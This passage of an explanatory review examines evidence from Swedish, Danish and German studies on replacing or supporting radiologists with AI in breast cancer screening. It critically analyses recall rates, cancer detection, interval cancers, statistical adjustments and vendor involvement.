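Replacing the second radiologist with AI adds 1,898 flags and removes 1,030, but it reduces recalls. The consensus discussion recalled about 16% of the women whom only the second radiologist had flagged and under 5% of those whom only the AI had flagged, so the change removes 160 recalls and adds 87. The hospital also detects more cancers.

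The lower recall rate therefore depended on radiologists dismissing 95% of the cases that only the AI flagged. If they had recalled 9% of those women instead of 5%, the recall rate would not have fallen. Recalls could rise at a hospital with a more cautious consensus discussion. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, similarly concludes that recalls fell in some screening programmes using AI and rose in others, apparently depending on the threshold and on how radiologists settled disagreements rather than on the algorithm.

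The price is more consensus discussions, about 1,560 for every 100,000 women, though the hospital saves 100,000 readings in return.

### What the study could not show

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and AI read every woman's mammogram, so the results for one radiologist plus AI are a projection. The radiologists knew that a colleague was reading the same mammogram, so the study can't show how they would read without a second radiologist. The Dutch data on double reading have the same limitation.

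The consensus discussion would also have been different if the AI had replaced a reader. In the study, when only the AI flagged a woman, the radiologists in the discussion knew that two colleagues, rather than one, had found nothing. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that this knowledge made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the flag. If so, the study underestimates how many extra cancers the AI can help find, and it may also underestimate the number of recalls.

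Even the figures for two radiologists do not quite represent ordinary double reading, because participants in the consensus discussion saw the AI's score for every woman, including those whom only a radiologist had flagged. A low score may have led them to dismiss some false alarms, and a high one may have led them to recall a woman with cancer whom they would otherwise have cleared. Ordinary double reading might therefore have led to more than 1,629 recalls or detected fewer than 250 cancers.

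The projection is weakest for AI alone. It suggests that a hospital with AI as the only initial reader would have found 246 cancers, almost as many as with two radiologists, and recalled 47% fewer women. But the radiologists who decided on those 861 recalls also knew what two colleagues had thought of each mammogram. In an AI-only programme, they would have had just the AI's output, and no doctor would have looked at the 94% of mammograms that the AI didn't flag. The researchers say that such a programme would first have to take account of earlier mammograms and of symptoms such as a lump.

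The hospital's 11 radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience, so they were a demanding comparison for the AI. But the study covered only one hospital and one make of mammography machine, which also limits how widely the results apply. The researchers had picked Insight MMG because it did best of three products in their own earlier test on Swedish images, so a hospital that buys a different product cannot assume the same result.

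### The hospital replaces a reader

S:t Göran signed a contract with Lunit before the study appeared in print. According to Capio S:t Göran, it signed in May 2023 after a risk analysis that also covered ethical and legal questions. The hospital called itself the first breast centre in the world to replace one of two radiologists after validating the software in this way. It planned to move the radiologist no longer needed for screening to more advanced diagnostic work.

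Karolinska Institutet (2023), the Stockholm medical university where several of the researchers work, says routine use began in June 2023. The study was published that September. Lunit had reimbursed the hospital for study costs and paid speaker fees to Fredrik Strand, the study's senior researcher. The paper states that the funders had no part in the design, analysis or writing.

### Before and after

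Karin Dembrower, who led the study at the hospital and was one of its 11 radiologists, presented the first results from routine care in December 2024 at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. She compared nine months of screening with AI, from July 2023 to March 2024, to the same months of 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. The details come from two accounts of her talk, AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) and a press release from the vendor, Lunit's *Real-World Validation* (2024).

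| | Two radiologists (2018–19) | One radiologist plus AI (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 16,217 | 26,629 |
| Women flagged | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| Women recalled | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Cancers found | 93 | 154 |
| Detection rate as reported | 4.8 per 1,000 | 5.5 per 1,000 |
| Detection rate worked out from the counts | 5.7 per 1,000 | 5.8 per 1,000 |
| PPV of recall, AuntMinnie | 15.3% | 22.5% |
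| PPV of recall, Lunit | 16.9% | 22.1% |

The shares of women flagged and recalled are close to the 8.9% and 2.8% that ScreenTrustCAD had projected for one radiologist plus AI. This suggests that the consensus discussion kept recalls down even after AI replaced the second human reader.

The claim that detection rose by 15% is much weaker. Dividing the cancers by the women screened gives nearly the same rate in both periods, and neither account explains why the reported rates are lower than this. Perhaps they leave out some of the cancers. The two PPVs reported for the earlier period also differ, and 93 cancers among the roughly 450 women recalled would give a PPV of 20%, higher than both. Even if the reported detection rates are right, they correspond to only about 78 and 146 cancers. Applying the calculation used earlier for MASAI's interval cancers to these counts gives a ratio of 1.15,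 with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.51, so chance alone could explain the increase.

The five-year gap also makes other causes possible. The women screened were different, and the radiologists may have been too. If the pandemic had delayed invitations, tumours would have had longer to grow between screens, and the hospital would have found more of them per 1,000 women with or without AI.

Some of the practical gains are easier to believe. Reading time fell by 36%, according to both accounts. Dembrower says in the press release that radiologists no longer work overtime in the evenings and at weekends, and that the wait for a clinical mammogram, the kind used to investigate a symptom or a suspicious screen, fell from five or six weeks to nothing. Screening itself was still behind schedule in 2025, when the hospital invited women every 25.5 months on average, against a target of 24, according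 to Capio S:t Göran's quality report for that year, *Kvalitetsredovisning Mammografimottagningen*.

Nicholls's article *One AI, one radiologist* reports newer figures that Dembrower gave at a European breast imaging conference in September 2025. Recalls had fallen by 26%, while detection had risen by 12.2% and the PPV of recall by 55.5%. The article doesn't give the numbers of women or cancers behind these percentages, or the periods compared, so readers can't check them or tell why the fall in recalls had more than doubled since the previous talk. Capio S:t Göran made a more modest claim in 2025, quoting Dembrower as saying that the hospital recalls slightly fewer women than before and finds slightly more cancer. Its quality report confirms that AI was still reading screening mammograms that year, when the hospital performed 54,700 screens, but includes no recall or detection rates.

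The team has published at least one more peer-reviewed paper since 2023. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the women screened in 2021 and 2022 to examine how the consensus discussion treated flags from different readers. The before-and-after comparison does not seem to have appeared in a journal. For now, the evidence that reader replacement works in routine care consists of conference talks by the doctor who introduced it, a vendor's press release and brief statements from the hospital.

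### Still no interval cancers

None of these figures includes the cancers that every reader missed. The researchers planned to follow the women for 23 months, which ended in May 2024 for the last of them. Dembrower said that interval cancer results would be available by June 2025, according to AuntMinnie, but they do not seem to have appeared by October 2026. MASAI's 82 and 93 interval cancers can't substitute for these results, because that trial kept a second radiologist for the most suspicious mammograms.

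The follow-up results, when they appear, won't settle whether replacing the second reader with AI leaves more interval cancers than double reading. The 19 cancers that only the AI flagged were all found at screening, so nobody can tell how many would have become interval cancers without the AI and how many would have been found at the next screen. The same is true of the 8 that only the second radiologist flagged. The follow-up can show how many women with interval cancers had a flag that the consensus discussion dismissed, and it will allow a rough estimate of sensitivity.

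Data on the women screened since June 2023 could be more informative, because these women actually had only one human reader. Two years have now passed for everyone screened in the first nine months of routine use, but that group is too small on its own. At the rate in MASAI's control group, the hospital could expect about 47 interval cancers among them and 29 among the women from 2018 and 2019. Even if the two rates were identical, the confidence interval would run from 37% fewer interval cancers with AI to 59% more. Several years of data would narrow it considerably, since the hospital now screens more than 50,000 women a year.

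*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a British study, tested Google's system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI flagged a quarter of the mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer, and in a simulation, putting it in the second reader's place raised detection by 17.7%. These results are a reason to expect fewer interval cancers when AI replaces a reader. But the gain in detection was simulated, and flagging an early tumour prevents an interval cancer only if the radiologists accept the flag. At S:t Göran, the consensus discussion dismissed nearly all the flags that came from the AI alone.

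Pascal Baltzer, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, spoke in the same session as Dembrower in 2025. He supported using AI in screening but said that it was not yet meant to replace radiologists and that interval cancer data should come next. Nicholls reports that attention at S:t Göran has already moved to screening in which AI is the only initial reader.

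## What changed when Denmark's Capital Region dropped the second reader for low-risk mammograms?

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, introduced AI into routine breast screening on 18 November 2021, before either Swedish study had reported results. The whole programme made the switch that day without a trial, and researchers later compared women screened before it with women screened after it. Their study describes AI in everyday use, but the pandemic and a shortage of radiologists make it hard to tell how much of the change in results came from the AI.

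### A cautious version of a simulated plan

The programme covers about 220,000 women aged 50 to 69, and women who have had breast cancer can keep attending until they are 79. Before the switch, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, taking one to three minutes each. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026), a lecture to Danish doctors, the programme's head, Ilse Vejborg, says the main goal was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable.

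Her group had first run the software on 114,421 stored examinations from 2014 and 2015. With AI as the only reader, set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, false positives would have risen from 2,107 to 5,825. The group also tested a mixed procedure in which AI alone cleared the mammograms with the lowest scores and recalled women with the very highest, while two radiologists read the rest. This would have lowered sensitivity slightly, from the radiologists' 70.8% to 69.7%, and reduced their false positives by a quarter.

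The region adopted a more cautious procedure, in which a radiologist still reads every mammogram and no score triggers a recall. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (2024), describe how it worked:

1. Transpara, the product used in MASAI, scored each examination from 1 to 10.
2. If the score was 5 or lower, one radiologist read the mammogram. On 3 May 2022 the region raised this threshold to 7.
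3. If the score was higher, two radiologists read it independently and could see the AI's marks.

The single readers were 19 senior radiologists who worked full-time in breast imaging. A case went to a consensus discussion or a third experienced radiologist if a single reader flagged a mammogram the AI had rated low-risk, or if two readers disagreed, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*.

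Like the Swedish MASAI trial, the Danish programme used AI triage, but it kept a second reader for 33% of mammograms, compared with about 8% in MASAI.

### More cancers from fewer recalls

Lauritzen and colleagues compared women screened between October 2020 and 17 November 2021 with those screened in the first eleven months of AI use. They counted a cancer as found by screening if a biopsy or surgery confirmed it, and they followed every woman for at least 180 days.

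| | Before AI (60,751 women) | With AI (58,246 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,875 (3.09%) | 1,430 (2.46%) |
| Cancers found | 423 (7.0 per 1,000) | 480 (8.2 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 1,452 (2.39%) | 950 (1.63%) |
| PPV of recall | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Invasive share of cancers found | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Invasive cancers of 1 cm or less | 127 of 347 (36.6%) | 164 of 365 (44.9%) |
| Invasive cancers not in the lymph nodes | 253 of 330 (76.7%) | 273 of 351 (77.8%) |

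The recall rate fell by 20.5% and the false-positive rate by 32%, while the detection rate rose by 18%. All the differences except the one for lymph nodes are statistically significant. Not counting consensus discussions, double reading of the second group would have taken 116,492 readings, and the radiologists avoided 38,977 (33.5%) of them.

Per 10,000 women, radiologists found about 6 more invasive cancers and 6 more cases of DCIS. The detection rate for DCIS, which is much rarer to begin with, rose by 60%, compared with 11% for invasive cancer. The calculation used earlier for MASAI's interval cancers gives a confidence interval for the change in invasive cancers from a 4% fall to a 28% rise, so chance could explain the increase. In an editorial quoted in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*,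 the American radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald warn that the higher detection rate may not mean fewer interval cancers or better outcomes for patients. They also consider 180 days too short to judge how many cancers the readers missed.

### What the single readers found

Vejborg's lecture gives separate figures for the low-risk group up to the end of 2022. A single radiologist read 53,438 mammograms and recalled 215 women, of whom 14 had cancer. This rate of one cancer in about 3,800 readings is not far from the one in 5,000 among MASAI's low-risk women. A second reader who added the same proportion of cancers as in the Dutch study described earlier would have found about two more, but would have had to read all 53,438 mammograms again.

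The 14 cancers also support keeping the remaining reader. Each was new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, and the software could not compare the two images. RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024) describes a 62-year-old woman whose mammogram scored 2, with nothing marked by the AI. The radiologist recalled her because some tissue had looked different at her last screen, and an ultrasound showed an invasive tumour 25 mm across.

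These figures don't show how many cancers the single readers missed. The readers knew that the AI had rated these mammograms as probably normal, which may have made them less attentive. A programme that used less experienced readers for low-risk mammograms might miss some of the cancers that these 19 specialists caught.

### The women had waited longer

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the new method from those of other changes at about the same time. In the Capital Region, the largest known other change was in the time between screens. The pandemic and the shortage of radiologists had caused delays, and the median interval grew by almost five months, from 845 days before AI to 993 days with it.

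The interval between screens and the detection rate both rose by 18%. If detection rose in exact proportion to the time since the last screen, the delay alone would account for nearly the whole gain. The delay's true effect is probably smaller, because some of the tumours that had more time to grow would have caused a lump before the next screen, and because women attending for the first time had no previous screen.

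Lauritzen and colleagues acknowledged the problem and responded by comparing women who had waited equally long. Vejborg gives the resulting detection rates per 1,000 women, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Time since last screen | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 to 2.33 years | 7.3 (6.3 to 8.4) | 10.3 (4.5 to 16.1) |
| 2.33 to 2.66 years | 6.4 (5.3 to 7.5) | 9.6 (7.7 to 11.5) |
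| 2.66 to 3.00 years | 6.6 (0.8 to 12.5) | 7.7 (6.8 to 8.7) |

Detection was higher with AI in every row, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the longer interval was not the only cause. But the difference is statistically significant only in the middle row, and the two groups' screening intervals barely overlap. Most women screened with AI are in the bottom row, where the wide confidence interval suggests that fewer than 1,000 women from before the switch were available for comparison. With AI, detection was also lowest among the women who had waited longest, the opposite of what tumour growth would produce. That may be chance, or the women who got an earlier appointment may have differed in other ways.

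Tumour size is better evidence that the AI helped. A longer wait alone should lead to larger tumours, yet the share of small ones rose. Radiologists found 2.8 invasive cancers of up to 1 cm per 1,000 women, up from 2.1, and slightly fewer that were larger.

### Recalls had risen just before the switch

The 20.5% fall in recalls after AI was introduced was mostly a return to an earlier level from an unusually high one. The region recalled 2.5% of women in the screening round that ended in September 2020, according to Vejborg. The rate rose to 3.09% in the year before AI and fell to 2.46% afterwards. Vejborg's lecture gives no reason for the rise.

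The stored examinations from 2014 and 2015 provide another baseline. In those years, radiologists recalled 2.5% of women, 1.84% of women had a false positive, and screening found 6.9 cancers per 1,000. Against this baseline, recalls with AI were almost unchanged, and false positives were 11% lower, compared with 32% lower against the year before the switch. The detection rate was still about 19% higher, so an unusual year before the switch can't explain the increase in detection.

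The time saved also depends on the baseline. Vejborg estimates that one recall, with its extra images, ultrasound and possible biopsy, takes as much time as 30 to 50 readings. The region avoided about 370 recalls in eleven months if the baseline is the 3.09% recall rate, but fewer than 30 if it is the usual 2.5%. Avoiding 370 recalls would save as much time as 11,000 to 18,500 readings take.

Some of the fall in false positives may also have come from the new division of work rather than from better judgement. Either of two independent readers can flag a healthy woman, so removing one reader leaves fewer chances for a false positive. Giving the low-risk mammograms to 19 senior specialists could also have reduced false positives if the earlier pairs had included less experienced radiologists.

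Lauritzen and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of the triage from that of the AI's marks because the region had introduced both together, according to Hall's (2024) summary of the study's limitations in *Use of Mammography AI Leads to 12 Percent CDR Increase*. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases* reports that they planned to measure the two effects separately in later work, along with the value of having earlier images.

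### An unexplained swing after the threshold change

When the region raised the threshold from 5 to 7, more mammograms went to a single reader. Recalls fell further, from 2.69% to 2.26% of women, and false positives fell from 1.82% to 1.47%. Subtracting false positives from recalls gives cancer detection rates of 8.7 per 1,000 women before the change and 7.9 after, a decline that chance could explain.

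The share of invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes fell from 85.5% to 70.2% after the threshold changed, which would be worrying if the new threshold had caused it. Lauritzen and colleagues suggest that the numbers were small and varied considerably from month to month. Their percentages and totals imply that 25 of 173 women had affected lymph nodes before the change and 53 of 178 after it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons, although a researcher who checks many indicators will occasionally find one.

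Still, the new threshold is unlikely to be the cause. Removing a second reader can make a programme miss cancers, but it can't add 28 women with affected lymph nodes to those it detects. The low-risk group had only 14 detected cancers in total. Something else probably changed between the two halves of the year, perhaps the length of the delays or the mix of women who attended. That change could also have affected the comparison between the years before and after AI.

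A comparison with another Danish region that had similar delays but no AI over the same months would have helped. If detection had also risen there, the Capital Region's increase would be hard to credit to the software. Introducing AI one clinic at a time, in random order, would have been even better.

### Interval cancers stayed level

The researchers expected to have full two-year follow-up of the first women screened with AI around November 2024. In a February 2026 lecture, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next step. The University of Copenhagen had described the 2024 study as an evaluation of nearly three years of AI use, but the study included data from only the first eleven months of that use.

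A larger analysis by Lauritzen and colleagues does include interval cancers. It covers 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. Its abstract is undated and does not name the region, but the lead author and the use of AI for both triage and decision support suggest the Capital Region. The study may not have been peer reviewed, so its figures are provisional.

According to the abstract, sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, and the "interval cancer ratio" fell from 30.3% to 26.7% (p = 0.049 for both). Both changes reflect the same improvement, because the ratio is the share of all cancers that surfaced between screens, which equals 100% minus the sensitivity.

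Figures in the abstract imply that the rate of interval cancers was about the same before and after AI was introduced. Before AI, screening found 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women screened, which was 69.7% of the total. The total was therefore 9.3 per 1,000, and the remaining 2.8 were interval cancers. The same calculation for women screened with AI also gives 2.8.

| | 2014–15 | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
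| Women screened | 114,421 | 114,823 | 156,151 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Interval cancers within two years, per 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 69.7% | 73.3% |

On these figures, AI did not reduce interval cancers in Denmark. Sensitivity improved only because screening found more cancers, which also accounts for most of the improvement in MASAI. The women screened with AI had more cancers in total, which could reflect earlier detection, the longer wait before their screen or overdiagnosis.

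A steady interval cancer rate is still a good result for a programme that set out to save work. The percentages imply roughly 320 interval cancers before AI and 440 with it, far more than MASAI's 175. The ratio of the two rates is about 1.0, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.16. That interval is narrower than MASAI's, and its upper end is below the 20% increase that the Swedish researchers had set as their limit. But it accounts only for chance, not for differences between the women or the years, which randomisation controlled for in Sweden.

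The abstract also reports 36% fewer readings, a slightly larger drop than in the first eleven months, and a higher share of cancers with a favourable outlook, such as luminal A tumours. The programme has since moved to version 2.1 of Transpara, so even these newer results may not reflect how the current software performs.

The live screening figures described here come from one of Denmark's five regions. Researchers have simulated AI-supported reading for the Region of Southern Denmark using stored mammograms.

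## What did the German study show, given that two radiologists still read every mammogram?

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists read every woman's mammogram, as they would have done without AI. The researchers compared women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had AI support with women for whom neither did. The study can therefore show whether AI helps two radiologists find more cancers, but not whether one radiologist would be enough.

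*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended screening between July 2021 and February 2023. The images came from 12 screening sites and five makes of mammography machine, and 119 radiologists read them. This variety is an advantage over the two Swedish studies, which each relied on the radiologists of a single clinic.

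### A tag before the reading, an alert after it

The software, Vara MG from the Berlin company Vara, is a mammogram viewer with built-in AI. It also uses any earlier images of the woman. One model assigns the normal tags and is tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, while a second model, tuned to avoid false alarms, controls the safety net. Radiologists can open a list of only the tagged examinations and read them one after another. The images carry no marks during the reading. An alert appears only if the radiologist calls a mammogram normal and its score is above the safety net's threshold. If the radiologist flags a mammogram, the case goes to the consensus discussion as usual.

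Most of the remaining examinations have neither a tag nor an alert, but the missing tag is still informative, because all but 45 of the 2,881 cancers found in the study were in untagged examinations.

### Radiologists chose when to use it

For each examination, each radiologist chose between Vara's viewer and the usual one. Eisemann and her co-authors put a woman in the AI group if at least one radiologist submitted the reading in Vara's viewer. That group had 260,739 women, and for 152,970 of them only one radiologist used the viewer. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

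During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because annotations made in different viewers did not display well together in the consensus discussion, and because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once.

As a result, the AI group contained 59% of the tagged examinations but 53% of the others. Even this small gap matters because nearly all the cancers are in the untagged examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that shares of 66.8% and 61.7% would make the two groups' detection rates differ by 13.6% even if the AI had no effect. They therefore replaced their original analysis plan with one that corrects for the radiologists' choices.

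### Two sets of results

| Per 1,000 women | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
| Invasive cancers | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3 to 21.3) |
| DCIS | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (29.6 to 116.8) |
| Consensus discussions | 124.0 | 109.4 | 112.7 | 111.1 | +1.4% (−0.9 to 3.9) |
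| Recalls | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to 1.7) |
| Biopsies | 10.9 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 | +8.2% (−0.4 to 17.6) |

After adjustment, radiologists with AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women than radiologists without it, and recalled about as many women. The researchers aimed to show that detection was at most 10% lower with AI. The confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero, so AI support met their criteria for superiority. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS (discussed in a later section), and chance could explain the increase in invasive cancers.

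Before adjustment, detection was only 8% higher with AI and recalls were 16% higher. The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall, so the study's main findings depend on how reliable the adjustment is.

### How overlap weighting corrects for the choice of viewer

Suppose one pair of radiologists reads 20,000 mammograms. Half are tagged normal and, for simplicity, contain no cancer. In the other half, the pair finds 15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with AI and 12 without, so the true effect of AI is a 25% increase in detection. The pair uses the AI viewer for 80% of the tagged mammograms and 40% of the untagged ones.

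| | Tagged normal | Not tagged | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI viewer | 8,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 5.0 |
| Usual viewer | 2,000 | 6,000 | 72 | 9.0 |

The raw rates make it look as if AI reduces detection by 44%. Overlap weighting gives each mammogram a weight equal to the probability that a mammogram of its kind would have ended up in the other group:

1. A tagged mammogram has an 80% chance of being read with AI. Those read with AI therefore get a weight of 0.2 and those read without it 0.8. Both groups now count as 1,600 tagged mammograms (8,000 × 0.2 and 2,000 × 0.8).
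2. An untagged mammogram has a 40% chance, so the weights are 0.6 with AI and 0.4 without. Both groups count as 2,400 untagged mammograms.
3. The 60 cancers found with AI count as 36 in 4,000 mammograms, or 9.0 per 1,000. The 72 found without it count as 28.8 in 4,000, or 7.2 per 1,000.
4. Dividing 9.0 by 7.2 gives 1.25, the true gain of 25%.

Eisemann and her co-authors estimated these probabilities from both the tag and the "reader set", meaning the two or three radiologists who read the mammogram. There were 547 reader sets. A set that always used Vara's viewer gets a weight of zero, because it has no readings in another viewer to compare with. The adjusted results therefore mostly describe radiologists who switched between viewers. The weighting also reduces precision, and the confidence interval for detection is about as wide as that of a randomised study with half as many cancers.

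The published counts allow a partial check of what the correction did.

| Per 1,000 examinations, unadjusted | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, tagged normal | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Cancers, not tagged | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Recalls, tagged normal | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Recalls, not tagged | 91.6 | 69.9 |

With the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations in both groups, these rates would make detection 23% higher with AI, compared with 8% in the raw data. The raw figures understate the gain because the AI group had a larger share of easy cases.

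The difference in case mix can't explain the recall figures. The AI group had more easy cases, which lead to few recalls, so its recall rate should have looked too low. With an equal mix, it would have been 28% higher than the control group's. The adjusted fall of 2.5% must therefore come from the correction for reader sets, which implies that radiologists who recall many women anyway used Vara's viewer more often. This is plausible, because recall habits vary, but the claim of stable recalls then depends heavily on one part of the statistical model.

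### Do the researchers' checks settle it?

Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways. Adjusting for age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist as well left the gain at 17.6%. When they adjusted for individual radiologists instead of reader sets, the gain was 19.0%. The result also held in random subsets of the data, but this only tests for chance, since a bias throughout the data would also be in every subset.

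In the placebo analysis, the researchers kept the statistical model but replaced the use of AI with a placebo that could not affect detection, so a sound method should find no effect. The average difference was only 0.8%, and they conclude that no bias from the radiologists' reading habits remained. But the confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a bias more than half the size of the reported gain. It also can't detect a bias whose cause the researchers didn't know about.

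The correction may leave some bias because it treats all untagged mammograms alike, although some are far more suspicious than others. The software also scored the control group's mammograms. Among untagged mammograms, 3.7% in the AI group scored above the safety net's threshold, compared with 3.3% in the control group. If this difference also exists within reader sets, the AI group had slightly more cancer to find, and part of the gain is not due to the software.

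Other features of the study could hide some of the AI's effect. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI. Radiologists could also see in Vara's worklist that an examination had no normal tag, and then open it in the usual viewer. They already knew part of the AI's assessment in those cases, but the reading counted towards the control group.

The researchers added some of these analyses after the first round of peer review. *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI"* lists new analyses from July 2024 and a diagram of the assumed causes and effects from October 2024. But the data and code are public, so anyone can test a different correction.

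AI support probably raised cancer detection in Germany, since the randomised MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI. The size of the increase is much less certain, and the evidence that recalls did not rise is even weaker.

### From 3,959 suspicious mammograms to 204 cancers

| Step in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score above the safety net's threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown after a radiologist called the mammogram normal | 2,233 |
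| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Consensus discussion recalled the woman | 541 |
| Woman had cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, and about half of the cases in which they accepted one were dismissed at the consensus discussion. Of the women recalled from the remaining cases, 38% had cancer, more than twice the share among all recalled women. Eisemann and colleagues describe an invasive tumour that neither radiologist noticed until the alert outlined distorted tissue in the woman's right breast.

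The researchers write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, but this may not be true. According to the notes to the study's public dataset, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an alert counts as accepted if any one radiologist accepted it. The other radiologist may have flagged the mammogram independently, in which case it would have gone to the consensus discussion anyway.

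The safety net also doesn't fully explain the higher detection rate. The 204 cancers found through the safety net amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0, but too few were DCIS to account for it. Only 61 were DCIS, or 0.2 per 1,000, whereas the adjusted detection rate for DCIS rose by 0.6 per 1,000 (confidence interval 0.3 to 0.8). Radiologists may have looked harder at mammograms without a normal tag, or the two groups may have differed in a way the adjustment did not capture.

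### What radiologists found behind the normal tag

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged normal, or one in about 7,700. Radiologists in the control group found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI had also rated normal, or one in about 4,300. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36.

The calculation used earlier for MASAI's interval cancers gives a ratio of 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to just under 1.00, so the difference is borderline statistically significant. The counts are also not adjusted for who read the mammograms. But the difference is what one would expect if the tag made radiologists less careful, a possibility that a later section examines.

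Radiologists read the tagged examinations faster. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a safety net result, and 99 seconds for those above the safety net's threshold. The mean was 39 seconds for tagged examinations and 67 seconds for all others, which the researchers report as 43% less time.

That 43% is not the time saved by AI, because normal mammograms are usually quicker to read anyway. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so the study doesn't show how long the same mammograms would have taken without the tag.

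### The scenario in which nobody reads the tagged examinations

Eisemann and her co-authors also calculated what would have happened if the AI alone had cleared the examinations it tagged normal. They kept the AI group's results for the untagged examinations and assumed that the tagged ones had led to no consensus discussions, recalls or detected cancers. The adjusted detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was 15% lower, at 32.6 per 1,000 women compared with 38.3. There would have been 56.7% fewer readings, because the AI tagged that share of all examinations in the study as normal.

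The article calls this scenario "fictitious". In reality, radiologists read all of those examinations. If the tagged ones were removed from the worklist, the rest would contain about 14 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6, with few easy cases among them. PRAIM can't show whether radiologists would then become more alert, or tire sooner and recall more women.

The calculation may also underestimate the cancers lost, because it subtracts only the 20 that radiologists found in the AI group, where they could see the tag. At the control group's rate, the loss would be about 0.13 cancers per 1,000 women screened instead of 0.08. Both numbers are small, but neither includes cancers the radiologists also missed. German rules still require two doctors to read each mammogram.

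The 56.7% is a theoretical gain, because radiologists at every site in the study still read these mammograms. *PRAIM*, an article on Vara's website, nevertheless describes it as "not a theoretical efficiency gain" but "a practical path forward".

### The vendor's part in the study

Vara funded PRAIM and helped design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the article. Three of the 14 authors were Vara employees with stock options, including the joint first author Stefan Bunk, the company's chief technology officer. Five others were radiologists who took part in the study as Vara's customers. The senior author, Alexander Katalinic of the University of Lübeck, had received consulting and speaker fees from the company. Two Lübeck researchers did the statistical analysis, which Bunk and another Vara employee reviewed.

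The data came from Vara's product-monitoring database, which draws on the screening programme's official records. The company's involvement matters more than it would in a randomised trial, because the researchers had to choose a new method of analysis during the study and the results depend on that choice. However, they tested the candidate methods on simulated data, and only overlap weighting combined with a simple regression was both unbiased and precise enough.

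### No interval cancers yet

The researchers followed each woman for at least 200 days, long enough to record cancers found at screening but too short to count interval cancers. They said they would do further analyses after two to three years. The last women reached the two-year mark in February 2025, but no results seem to have appeared by October 2026. The German programme's standard for comparisons with the cancer registry is 48 months, so complete data would not be available until 2027.

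At about 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, PRAIM's participants would have had more than 900, five times as many as in MASAI, so the follow-up results could be very informative. They could also show how many of the 1,156 women whose radiologists rejected an alert later developed cancer.

### A third reader instead of an alert

Another German study also kept both radiologists but had the AI read every mammogram independently. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, enrolled 15,372 women at the six sites of one screening unit between August 2023 and February 2024 and analysed results for 15,356. Two of ten radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI, Transpara 1.7.3, sent every mammogram it scored 10 to the consensus discussion. Its maker says it uses the same algorithm as the version in MASAI. All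 the women had all three readings, so the choice of viewer could not distort the comparison as it did in PRAIM.

| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women sent to the consensus discussion | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |
| PPV of recall | 15.2% | 13.7% |

The AI raised detection by 9.5%, with a confidence interval from about 5% to 17%. But finding the 10 additional cancers required 861 more consensus discussions and led to 139 more false alarms, about 14 per additional cancer. PRAIM, by contrast, reported hardly any increase in discussions or recalls after adjustment.

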